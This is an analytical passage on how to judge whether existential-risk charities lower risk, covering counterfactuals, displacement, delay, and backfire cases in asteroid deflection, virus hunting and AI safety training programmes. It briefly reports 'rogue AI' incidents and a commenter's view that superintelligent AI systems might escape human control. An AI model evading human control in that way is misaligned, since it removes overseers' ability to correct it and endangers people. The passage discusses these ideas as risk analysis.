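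The largest guesses are in the middle of the table, where concern has to become binding policy in several rival countries. Those links are at least testable, because we can see whether bills pass and governments sign agreements. If the links hold, it will be hard to tell how much MIRI contributed. In autumn 2026 MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It listed a resignation from Anthropic, calls from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees for a slowdown, and the incidents with rogue AI.

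## Asking what would have happened without the charity

Rogue AI systems and worried company staff would have got people talking about the danger of AI in 2026 even if MIRI had closed in 2020. To find out what MIRI changed, an evaluator has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the charity's work. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rules out randomised trials of existential-risk work. Researchers can't start several worlds and try a different strategy in each.

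Comparing the world before and after a charity's work is a poor way to measure its effect, because some of the change might have happened anyway. Suppose DNA companies screened 40% of orders when a charity started and 70% five years later. If they would have reached 65% without the charity, it deserves credit for only five of the 30 percentage points.

Every step in a charity's causal chain can work as intended without reducing the overall risk. Someone else might have done the same work, or the charity's staff might otherwise have done something equally useful. The work might also only delay the catastrophe, or a different hazard might cause it instead.

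### Replacement

The estimate of 0.3 basis points for the DNA-screening charity assumed that nobody else would have supplied similar software. If there is only a 0.4 chance of that, the estimate becomes

0.4 × 0.3 basis points = 0.12 basis points

or 96,000 expected deaths averted instead of 240,000.

Like the other numbers in the chain, the 0.4 is conditional. It is the chance that nobody else would have done the work, *given that the software works and the main providers adopt it*. If the software works and companies want it, a rival would probably have succeeded too, so a donor who puts the overall chance of no successful rival at 0.4 should use a lower number here.

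The calculation also gives the charity no credit if a rival would have replaced it, even years later. If a rival would have released equally good software two years later, the charity still provides two years of screening, whose value depends on when the danger comes. If the danger is spread evenly over the roughly 75 years left in this century, those two years are worth 2/75 of 0.3 basis points. Multiplying by the 0.6 chance of a rival adds only 0.005 basis points to the 0.12. If all the danger is instead spread evenly over the next five years, the two years add 0.072, for a total of 0.19.

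In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), the evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes that prepare people for jobs in AI safety. When a charity trains someone, their new job adds to the field only if they would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If these two conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, 100 placements add ten researchers. This estimate may be a little low, because an equally good candidate who is rejected might take another useful job that would have stayed empty.

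The Center for Global Development applies similar reasoning to fundraising, using the example of a nonprofit that wins a government contract over other bidders. Groups that share a goal advance it by increasing their total funding, and winning money from each other doesn't do that.

The opposite problem arises when a project would collapse if either of its two funders withdrew. Each can truthfully say that the project depended on its money and claim the full 0.12 basis points, so their claims add up to 0.24. A Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined, which here gives them 0.06 each. That is a sensible way to add up a field's achievements, but a donor whose partner has already committed should use the full 0.12, because all of it depends on the donor's decision.

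### Displacement

Even if nobody else would have made the screening software, the charity's staff might have reduced risk elsewhere. Suppose its two biologists leave a project on early detection of outbreaks, which then closes. If that project would have lowered the risk by 0.12 basis points, the charity's net effect is zero. If it would have lowered it by more, the charity has raised the risk by hiring them, even though its software works.

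Extra money doesn't solve this problem when the right people are scarce. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who suggests that AI safety lacks senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026 alone. The field may therefore give up mainly mentors' time when it adds a new fellowship. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the fellowship MATS, commented on the audit that mentors volunteer their time and that strong ones seem much rarer than strong fellows. Teaching may still be the best use of a mentor's time, but a count of graduates in jobs leaves out the research the mentor would have done instead.

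Money can displace work on a larger scale. *Coefficient Giving*, an encyclopedia entry on the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports critics' complaint that by "flooding" money into biosecurity, the grantmaker has absorbed much of the field's experienced research capacity and turned experts towards a narrow and extremely unlikely kind of disaster. If so, ordinary epidemics may get too little attention. But that would show a failure to reduce existential risk only if those experts had previously been doing more to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity.

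Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that many of the people AI safety research and policy groups are now hiring would do more good by starting or helping to lead organisations that bring others into the field. If she is right, some good research groups are keeping people from more valuable work. But her team funds efforts to bring people into the field, and she says she has no rigorous method for comparing those efforts with research.

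### Delay

Suppose a technology due to arrive in 2098 will have a 10% chance of destroying humanity when it arrives. A charity persuades governments to delay it until 2103. This century's risk falls by ten percentage points, which the charity could report as a reduction of 1,000 basis points, but people still face the same 10% risk in 2103.

Delay lowers the total risk if somebody uses the extra time for protection. If researchers spend the five years building a defence that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 7%, the delay reduces the risk by three percentage points, unless they would have finished the defence by 2098 anyway. A donor therefore needs to know who will do the protective work and whether they can do it during the delay. A ban could stop that work too, if researchers need the technology to test a defence. The case for MIRI's proposed halt to superintelligence depends on somebody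 using the time for protection, as does the case for any AI company postponing the training of a model.

Some dangers differ because people face them every year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts these "state risks" with the possibility that superintelligence is lethal, which it treats as a single trial that humanity either survives or doesn't. Suppose a new missile system would add a 0.01% chance of catastrophe for each year in service. Delaying it by five years lowers the total risk by about 0.05 percentage points, even if nobody does anything useful in the meantime. But if the military also retires it five years later than planned, the total risk stays the same.

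### Other hazards remain

If humanity faces two independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. Removing one hazard lowers the total risk to 10%, a reduction of nine percentage points rather than ten. The difference is the 1% chance that both hazards would have caused a catastrophe, in which case removing only one would not have prevented catastrophe.

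*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the same rule to any number of independent threats, multiplying the chances of surviving each one. Removing one hazard therefore lowers total risk by that hazard's risk times the chance of surviving all the others. If a hazard has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and the chance of surviving the others is 50%, removing it lowers total risk by five percentage points. If the screening charity's 0.12 basis point reduction applies only to pandemic risk, and other hazards carry a combined risk of 20%, the charity lowers total risk by 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.1 basis points.

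This correction is small unless the other risks are enormous. It can also raise the estimated benefit rather than lower it, because risks aren't always independent. A nuclear war might wreck the laboratories and hospitals needed to contain an outbreak of an engineered virus, so preventing the war would also lower the risk from the virus.

### One century or all of them

Surviving this century's hazards leaves those of the next. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in a single period, such as a century, from the cumulative risk that a catastrophe happens at least once over many periods. If the risk is *r* in every century, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is

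1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

If existential risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Suppose charities halve the risk in this century, to 10%, and have no effect on later ones. The chance of surviving all ten becomes 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or 12.1%. This cuts the risk by ten percentage points for this century, but by only about 1.3 over all ten.

Thorstad uses the distinction against a claim by Nick Bostrom about reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. A reduction that small requires at least a one in 100 million chance that humanity survives the billion years Bostrom considers. If the risk is the same in every century, it has to be below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many people who work on existential risk estimate for this century. Thorstad doubts that anything we do now can lower risks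 in the distant future by so much, since later generations will make their own decisions and we can't hold them to ours.

This is a good reason to be suspicious of a charity that claims to have reduced the risk for all time, but it doesn't show that the charity's work has no effect. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% multiplies the chance of surviving any longer period by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, whatever the later risks are. The improvement in percentage points gets very small when later centuries are dangerous, but it stays positive. Work that only moves a danger from this century to the next is an exception, because it lowers this century's risk but leaves the cumulative risk unchanged.

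The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, often called the time of perils. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) models this as several centuries of high risk followed by permanently low risk. The table applies that model to 50 centuries and shows the effect of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10%.

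| Risk per century without the work | Cumulative risk without it | Cumulative risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% throughout | 99.9986% | 99.9984% | 0.018 basis points |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.01% | 89.3% | 88.0% | about 130 basis points |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 36.3% | 28.3% | about 800 basis points |

The same achievement is more than 40,000 times as valuable in the last row as in the first. Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk would make a great difference, but he doubts that we are in such a period. He considers three reasons for expecting the risk to fall.

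Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how greater wisdom would cut the risk by as much as the argument needs. For example, governments in a united world would care about everyone's safety, not just their own country's. But two countries each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so their governments would have less than seven times as many people to protect.

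Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption becomes less valuable to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this the best of the three arguments. But Aschenbrenner models risk as coming from consumption, whereas most of the worry is about new technology, and he assumes that societies spend money optimally. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to send one towards it.

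The remaining hope is that humanity will spread to other planets. That would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

Thorstad mentions a fourth argument, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, only in a footnote. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a later version of the paper, a reader called Larks objected that this is the main reason most people expect the risk to fall. Wei Dai argued there that a civilisation that had already developed nearly every possible technology could defend itself against all known threats and would no longer face surprises. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, and Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20%. Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, thought that AI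 systems might escape human control in any century in which they are much more intelligent than people.

Dai's argument seems right about a civilisation that gets that far, but it leaves open how many dangerous centuries come first. A donor doesn't need to be certain that the last row of the table is correct, because even a 10% chance that it is makes the expected reduction about 80 basis points. And in every row the charity lowers the risk for this century, which is the claim a donor has some hope of checking.

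### How to learn about the counterfactual

An evaluator can check for replacement by looking at how far behind the competition was. If another group releases similar screening software three months after the charity does, that group must already have been working on it, and the charity probably gained only about three months. If no rival appears, that is weaker evidence that the charity was needed than it looks, because the charity's launch may have put rivals off. The evaluator should therefore look for signs of rival work from before the launch, such as job adverts, grant applications and unfinished prototypes.

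The evaluator can also interview the people who made the decision. The head of compliance at a DNA company could explain when the company decided to screen orders, which products it considered and what it would have bought if the charity's software had not existed. Ideally, the evaluator asks these questions before mentioning the charity. People tend to be polite about groups they like and to remember good decisions as their own, so emails and minutes from the time are better evidence than recollections.

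An evaluator can also compare funded projects with those that applied for money and didn't get it. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Founders Pledge set up with other funders in 2025, received nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave $5.44 million to 12 of them. An evaluator could check what had happened a year later to the projects that narrowly missed out. If most had found money elsewhere, the funded projects might have done so too. If most had never started, the funded projects probably wouldn't have started without the grants, though the rejected projects may also have been weaker.

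The report does not estimate what would have happened without the fund. But it describes a $400,000 grant for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, and says Founders Pledge developed the proposal with the researcher, based on its own earlier work. This is some evidence that another funder would not have made the grant instead, since no one else could have funded a proposal that didn't yet exist.

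A funder's departure can serve as a natural experiment, in which an event rather than a researcher separates otherwise similar groups. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work, an evaluator could have compared the groups that lost its money with similar groups that never had it. If other funders filled the gap within a year, much of the foundation's money was replaceable. The comparison fails if the funder left because the work was already going badly, or if a war changed nuclear policy at the same time.

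### What charities have estimated about themselves

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. When programmes discussed what would have happened without them, they relied on participants' own opinions. Funders had put at least $70 million into such programmes. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

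MATS was among the most open about this. In its *MATS alumni impact analysis*, former fellows could report that "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise" or that MATS had sped things up. Kidd cited figures from about two years earlier, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months. But "possibly" could mean a 5% chance. Thomas-Walters also notes that 46% of alumni answered the survey and that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without MATS.

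A newer survey, *Where do MATS alumni go*, has the same weakness. It covers 123 former fellows who answered in late 2025, and warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply and that respondents' views of MATS's effect are subjective.

Apollo Research shows why a single answer is hard to interpret. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. But according to Bergal, Hobbhahn read about superintelligence in 2015, took a master's and started a PhD to prepare for AI safety work, and did safety research on a grant before he joined MATS. MATS may well have been necessary for Apollo, but Hobbhahn would almost certainly have worked on AI safety somewhere. To judge the effect on the risk, one would also need to know whether another group would otherwise have started testing AI systems for deception.

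Bergal also reports a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2023 to evaluate its own grants. Of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% listed a programme that her team funded among the four main influences on their careers. University groups were listed most often, by 25%. This is good evidence that the programmes influenced people, but the survey left out people who took the same courses and went into other work, and people who might have entered the field by another route. One of her colleagues said that such programmes had greatly sped up a career in AI governance that would probably have happened anyway.

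Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who barely got into a programme with those who barely missed out. Most programmes score applications and accept people above some cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should be nearly equal in ability, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. If 60% of those who barely got in are working on AI safety 18 months later, compared with 50% of those who barely missed out, the programme raised the chance by about ten percentage points. Crediting the programme with the full 60% would overstate its effect sixfold. Researchers could apply this method to past cohorts using old scores and public career histories, with suitable privacy protections.

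Cohorts of 12 to 60 people are too small to give a clear answer, so several programmes would have to pool their data. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, objected that the three best participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the method can't measure the effect on those three. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, and a funder could at least use the study to decide whether to pay for ten more places. Kidd opposed choosing fellows by lottery because mentors want to pick their own and there is little time before powerful AI arrives, but those reasons don't apply to studying old applications.

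Groups that encourage donations have done more to estimate their counterfactual effect, partly because donors can say what they would otherwise have given. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (2025) estimates that someone who pledges 10% of their income gives about $100,000 over the pledge. Giving What We Can credits itself with only about $15,000 of that, after discounting for later donations, less effective charities and money that people would have given anyway. Its next evaluation, *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation* (2026), warns that its results are averages for past work and may not hold for the next dollar.

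Even these estimates depend heavily on how an organisation asks its questions. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* (2026) announces a study of data from 22 organisations. Among those with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the difference between their counterfactual estimates came from their methods rather than their donors. So if two AI safety programmes report counterfactual estimates of 80% and 40%, the gap could easily come from differences in their questionnaires.

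Surveys of participants also can't show whether an employer had another good candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, what they would have done if that person had not applied. The closest evidence of this kind that the audit found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

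## Looking for ways the work could raise the risk

Work that backfires raises the risk that the charity set out to lower. This is worse than doing work that a rival would have done anyway, which at worst wastes donors' money.

A charity's own causal chain can't show that its work raises the risk, so an evaluator can write a second chain that leads from the same activity to a higher risk. This chain needs the same elements as the first, including someone who behaves differently because of the work. The evaluator then estimates the chance of each link, subtracts the expected harm from the expected benefit, and looks for evidence on the links that could change the result.

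### Tools that can cause the disaster they prevent

A device that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth might also push a harmless asteroid onto one. Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* that this made deflection technology more dangerous than the asteroids. They supported looking for asteroids and thought a proposed $300 million telescope survey was a reasonable precaution, but they opposed building deflection technology before anyone had found a threatening asteroid.

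Sagan and Ostro put the chance of an impact that would wreck civilisation at about one in 5,000 per century. Having a deflection system ready would remove all of that risk if deflection always worked. But they expected a survey to give decades or centuries of warning, long enough to build the system after finding a threatening asteroid. Building it early helps only when the warning is too short. If that is true of one dangerous asteroid in 20, building early reduces the risk by only one in 100,000 per century, and an equal chance that somebody uses the system to cause a similar impact would cancel the benefit. Comets can arrive with only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them was more than civilisation could afford.

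They didn't estimate the chance of misuse, calling it unknown but probably much higher than the natural risk. Astronomers then knew of roughly 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide that cross Earth's orbit, and only about one of them a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. The survey would find nearly all of an estimated 2,000, so at the same rate an attacker would have a candidate every five years. The survey that Sagan and Ostro supported would therefore make misuse easier if anyone built a deflection system.

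The best reply is that asteroids make poor weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* points out that a defender only has to make an asteroid miss Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target, so a system good enough for defence may be useless for attack. The asteroid would probably take months to arrive, and other countries could see it coming and deflect it again. It would also devastate the attacker's own country, and anyone who wanted that could get a biological weapon for much less money.

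This argument is convincing for governments with ordinary military aims. Sagan and Ostro were more worried about a Hitler, a religious fanatic or a careless technician, but few such people will ever control a space programme. However, the reply about pushing the asteroid away assumes that the victims also have a deflection system, and Sagan and Ostro thought it wildly unrealistic to rely on many countries holding the technology and keeping each other in check.

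Astronomers have tracked the vast majority of large asteroids, so a deflection system is less needed, and Founders Pledge considers misuse unlikely unless people settle other planets. A charity that promotes deflection therefore probably does little good or harm. An evaluator would have more reason to worry if a government wanted more precise steering than defence required, or kept its data on asteroid orbits secret. The risk also depends on the method of deflection. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* argues that protecting Earth from asteroids doesn't require nuclear explosives, which are the part of Sagan and Ostro's scenario with the most obvious other uses.

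### Research that creates or releases the threat

For ten years, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded PREDICT, a project to find animal viruses that might infect people. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2020), PREDICT identified 1,100 unique viruses, helped 60 laboratories and trained 6,200 people in 30 countries. These are all intermediate outcomes.

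USAID launched a $125 million successor, DEEP VZN, in October 2021. BMJ Group reports that in December two White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID's head to shut it down, and sceptics warned it could accidentally start a pandemic. USAID ended the project in 2023, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming". DEEP VZN had received about 10% of its money and had not yet started field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. The cancellation therefore shows that officials changed their minds about the danger, but the project provides no evidence of how dangerous such work is.

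Collecting viruses could cause a pandemic by accident, if a researcher caught one from an animal or a sample escaped from a laboratory. The biotechnologist Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, was more worried about what would happen if the research succeeded. He told a committee of the US Congress that thousands of people already had the skills to make a virus, but that none of them knew of one that would cause a new pandemic. Researchers who identified such a virus and published the result would give those people the knowledge they lacked.

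Esvelt asked the committee to assume that prediction would work perfectly, cause no accidents, and prevent every natural pandemic, which would mean about one every 20 years. If 5,000 people gained the ability to start a pandemic, and each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of doing so, there would be a deliberate pandemic about every 20 years, and the research would not have reduced the total number of pandemics. The tradeoff looks worse for existential risk, because natural pandemics are very unlikely to end humanity, while a malicious person might be trying to.

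Supporters of prediction, including EcoHealth Alliance and the Global Virome Project, believe that finding a virus early would speed up vaccines and help people avoid the animals that carry it. Esvelt replied that Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing the virus in advance would save hardly any time. He also rejected the claim that someone else will do the research anyway. He said terrorists mostly lack the ability, and powerful states have no use for a weapon that would kill their own people. His point about states is weaker, because militaries sometimes want weapons that make little sense, and Founders Pledge cites the Soviet Union's work on biological weapons as an example.

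Even strong critics of risky virology don't want scientists to ignore natural viruses. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, describes a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in which scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that the virus doesn't spread easily between people. EPTA's *Virus Field Research* reports that experts told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that collecting viruses in the field helps agencies predict and respond to outbreaks, but warned that it can expose the researchers to infection.

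Wain-Hobson objects to research that deliberately makes pathogens more dangerous, often called dangerous gain-of-function research. Its defenders hope to learn which changes to watch for in nature. Wain-Hobson challenges them to name one case in which it helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that such research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It also found broad consensus that the research can be dangerous, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The report is more a summary of opinion than a measurement, since seven of the 11 publications its literature search found were commentaries and two were research articles.

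In July 2026 the White House sided largely with the critics. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review any project that might turn into it. The policy doesn't mention collecting viruses from wildlife, but a project like PREDICT could still need approval under its rules for research in countries with weak oversight. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the policy's planned start date. An earlier suspension of funding stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews.

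To find out whether a virus research charity does harm, a donor can ask for its records of infections, escapes and near misses, and compare their number with the amount of work done. The donor should also ask who has used the results. If outbreak teams and vaccine developers have never used them, even a small chance of disaster is hard to justify. A clean safety record is weak evidence of safety, because a laboratory with a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic escape has a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

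### Warnings that teach the danger

An information hazard is a danger that comes from spreading true information. A charity that warns defenders about a weakness may also alert an attacker who could exploit it. Under the U.S. policy, information hazards are among the serious harms that can put biological research off limits.

Sagan and Ostro's own article is a mild example. To show that misuse was realistic, they named an asteroid that someone could divert into Earth, the year it would be possible and the total explosive power required. Publishing these details was defensible because hardly anyone could use them and a vaguer warning might not have persuaded officials. Someone who had identified a pandemic virus could not defend naming it on the same grounds if Esvelt is right that thousands of people could make it. His testimony warned Congress about the whole class of weapons without identifying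 a new one. That was enough detail to support the decision he wanted, which was to stop funding the search for such viruses.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If attackers already know about a weakness, keeping quiet only leaves defenders ignorant. Private warnings are also hard for outsiders to check and can be slow to work. USAID took about 19 months to end DEEP VZN after the White House officials first advised doing so, and congressional staff were also asking questions.

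Before a charity publishes a warning, a donor can ask an independent expert what it would newly enable a malicious reader to do, and whether officials need that detail to act. After publication, signs of harm would include other groups repeating the dangerous work, or investigators finding the publication among the papers of someone who had planned an attack. A lack of misuse so far is weak evidence of safety, because the publication stays available as technology makes it easier to use.

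### Protection that makes people careless

People sometimes respond to protection by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely. A charity could cause risk compensation by making dangerous laboratories safer. Suppose its training halves the chance of an accident in each experiment. If funders then feel able to pay for three times as many experiments, the expected number of accidents rises by 50%.

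In the dispute about the U.S. policy, ASM, an association of microbiologists, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make research safe instead of prohibiting it. That could lower the risk if the amount of dangerous research stays about the same. If training halved the chance of an accident in each experiment, it would increase the expected number of accidents only if the number of experiments more than doubled. A donor should therefore compare total accidents before and after the training, as well as accidents per experiment.

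People can also drop an older protection because they trust the new one too much. Suppose a DNA company's staff catch 80% of dangerous orders by checking each customer, and a charity gives the company software that catches 70%. If the two methods fail independently and the company uses both, it will miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of dangerous orders. But if its managers stop the customer checks, it will miss 30%, up from 20% before the charity's help, even though the software works as promised.

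Sagan liked to tell an ancient story of this sort. As Skeptic recounts it, the people of Camarina in Sicily drained a marsh to improve public health, not realising that it also kept their enemies out. Once it was gone, those enemies destroyed the city. Unlike the Camarinans, the managers of a DNA company would know what they were giving up.

Defenders of protective work usually argue that people often don't notice it, or have no reason to change what they do. Someone who doesn't know that a DNA company screens orders won't become more careless because of the screening. People are more likely to take less care when they can see the protection and gain something by relying on it, such as a lower wage bill. A donor could test for this by having an outside laboratory send the company disguised orders before it installs the screening software and again a year later. If the company catches fewer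 of them the second time, the software has probably replaced something better. Research can also give false assurance, for example when a misleading benchmark makes an AI system look safe.

### Campaigns that provoke the wrong reaction

A campaign can persuade the public that a danger is real and still leave people less safe. Sagan and Ostro feared that asteroid surveys would do this. They expected astronomers to publish maps crowded with the orbits of 30,000 objects, and expected thousands of near misses before anyone found an object about to hit Earth. They worried that frightened citizens would then demand a deflection system, which they considered more dangerous than the asteroids.

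A campaign for stricter rules can also lead to rules that are stricter than the campaigners wanted. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the U.S. policy's vague wording will make it unclear what the government will fund. ASM says the policy could shut down research the country needs to deal with outbreaks, while Wain-Hobson calls it excellent. A charity that campaigned for stricter rules would need to know who is right before claiming the policy as a success. It could find out by sampling the projects that lose their funding and asking reviewers with no stake in them how many were dangerous and how many were useful.

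Polarisation is a slower form of backlash. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) lists, among other harms, that activists can turn people against their own cause. Suppose quiet lobbying has a 40% chance of producing a treaty on some hazard within ten years, and the treaty would lower existential risk by ten basis points. A charity instead runs a loud campaign that wins over one political party. The other party then decides to oppose whatever its rival supports, and the chance of a treaty falls to 25%. The campaign has raised existential risk by 1.5 basis points, even though polls may show that more people than ever are worried about the hazard.

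The charity could reply that quiet lobbying was getting nowhere, or that the parties would have split over the treaty anyway. To test this, an evaluator could compare each party's support before and after the campaign, in places the campaign reached and in similar places it didn't. The evaluator could also check whether previously neutral politicians now mention the campaigners when they explain their opposition. Criticism doesn't always divide people. The critics of DEEP VZN came from both main parties, though much of their criticism was private.

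### Acting when others have held back

Suppose five groups are each able to carry out a project that would do harm. They all mean well, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the project safe. The chance that a given group gets it right is 0.9, so the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten groups and 88% with 20, even though no group has become more careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem and showed that well-meaning groups acting on their own judgement will go ahead more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where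 the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, gives three examples of the unilateralist's curse: the introduction of rabbits to Australia, leaks about weapons technology, and the possibility that one country will use geoengineering to cool the climate. In each case, one party can impose the result on everybody else.

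The groups could protect themselves by voting. If a project needs approval from three of the five, a harmful one goes ahead only when at least three groups misjudge it, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Groups can also misjudge good projects, and the table assumes that each group has a 10% chance of error on either kind.

| Rule for the five groups | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
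|---|---|---|
| Any one group may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Letting every group act alone almost guarantees that good projects happen, while giving every group a veto almost guarantees that harmful ones don't. The published version of *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a norm against acting alone. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without society's consent and notes the paper's concession that history does not clearly support its principle. Each position can be right about some projects. If a vote wrongly blocks a useful vaccine study, someone can propose it again next year, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger when the harm would be permanent.

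A group that learns what other groups decided can use their decisions as evidence. Suppose five groups independently judge whether a project is good or harmful, each is right 90% of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. One group judges the project good and the other four judge it harmful. The chance of that pattern is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ if the project is harmful and 0.9 × 0.1⁴ if it is good, so the odds are 729 to 1 that the lone group is wrong.

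Those odds hold only if the other groups considered the project and judged it harmful. They may instead have lacked the money or never thought of it. Groups with the same training that read the same papers also tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a harmful project going ahead would stay at 10% however many groups there were, and a vote would add no protection. A donor should therefore ask a charity who else could have done the work, whether they turned it down, and why.

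Rules that cover only some laboratories don't remove the unilateralist's curse. The July 2026 ban covers only federal money, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that Congress would have to pass new laws to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. Until it does, one private laboratory that thinks the danger is low can continue the research after every federally funded laboratory has stopped.

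### Why charities miss the harm they do

A charity's staff are mostly people who already believe in its work. Suppose 1,000 qualified people look at a harmful project and 10% of them wrongly think it is good. If the charity hires only from those 100, all its staff will think the project is good, but their agreement will not be evidence that it is. Employees who change their minds will tend to leave, so agreement may increase over time.

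Financial incentives also discourage people from pointing out such risks. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, once held a three-day workshop on intercepting asteroids. According to Sagan and Ostro, nobody there clearly said that the technology might be dangerous. They noted that the idea of saving Earth with nuclear weapons appealed to parts of the defence establishment when budgets were falling. Nobody had to be dishonest for this to happen. The participants had come to work out how to intercept asteroids, and a speaker who argued against doing so would have been arguing against future funding for everyone there.

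Esvelt had a similar complaint about virology. Under the rules when he testified, funding agencies and the scientists they funded were supposed to review the security risks of their own projects, and he said scientists were seldom encouraged to think about misuse. Under the 2026 policy, researchers still judge their own proposals first, but the independent review body can audit up to 25% of the cases in which they reported no danger, which gives them a reason to be careful.

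Many harms also fall outside what a charity measures. The charity that supplies screening software will count the dangerous orders its software catches, but it has no reason to count the staff a DNA company dismisses a year later, and the company has no reason to tell it. Someone has to look for such harms, and a donor could pay an outside critic to do so, for a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. Schmied quotes Karnofsky, who works on AI safety, as saying "we're always going to be prone to overestimate how robustly good our actions are".

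### Why a long list of harms isn't enough

Almost any activity has dozens of conceivable bad effects. Schmied lists eight for AI safety, from bad regulation to research that speeds up AI, and leaves out several as implausible. A commenter quickly added four more. The length of such a list depends mostly on how long people spend writing it, and a similar effort would produce a long list of ways doing nothing could be disastrous.

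Some of the items also can't both apply to the same policy. Schmied warns that centralising power makes authoritarian rule more likely and that decentralising it makes misuse more likely. Both worries are reasonable, but a policy that moves power in one direction should reduce one of these dangers as it increases the other, so it would be a mistake to count both against it.

Each possible harm should be judged by its probability multiplied by its size. The estimate for the DNA-screening charity, after allowing for possible rivals, was a risk reduction of 0.12 basis points. Ten ways the work might backfire, each with a one in 1,000 chance of adding one basis point of risk, would together add only 0.01 basis points of expected harm, and the charity would still do good. A single way with a 20% chance of adding one basis point would add 0.2, and the charity would do more harm than good. The donor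 should spend most of the available time on the 20% risk, starting with whether DNA companies really do dismiss their checkers.

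## A hard case: has AI safety work lowered the risk from AI?

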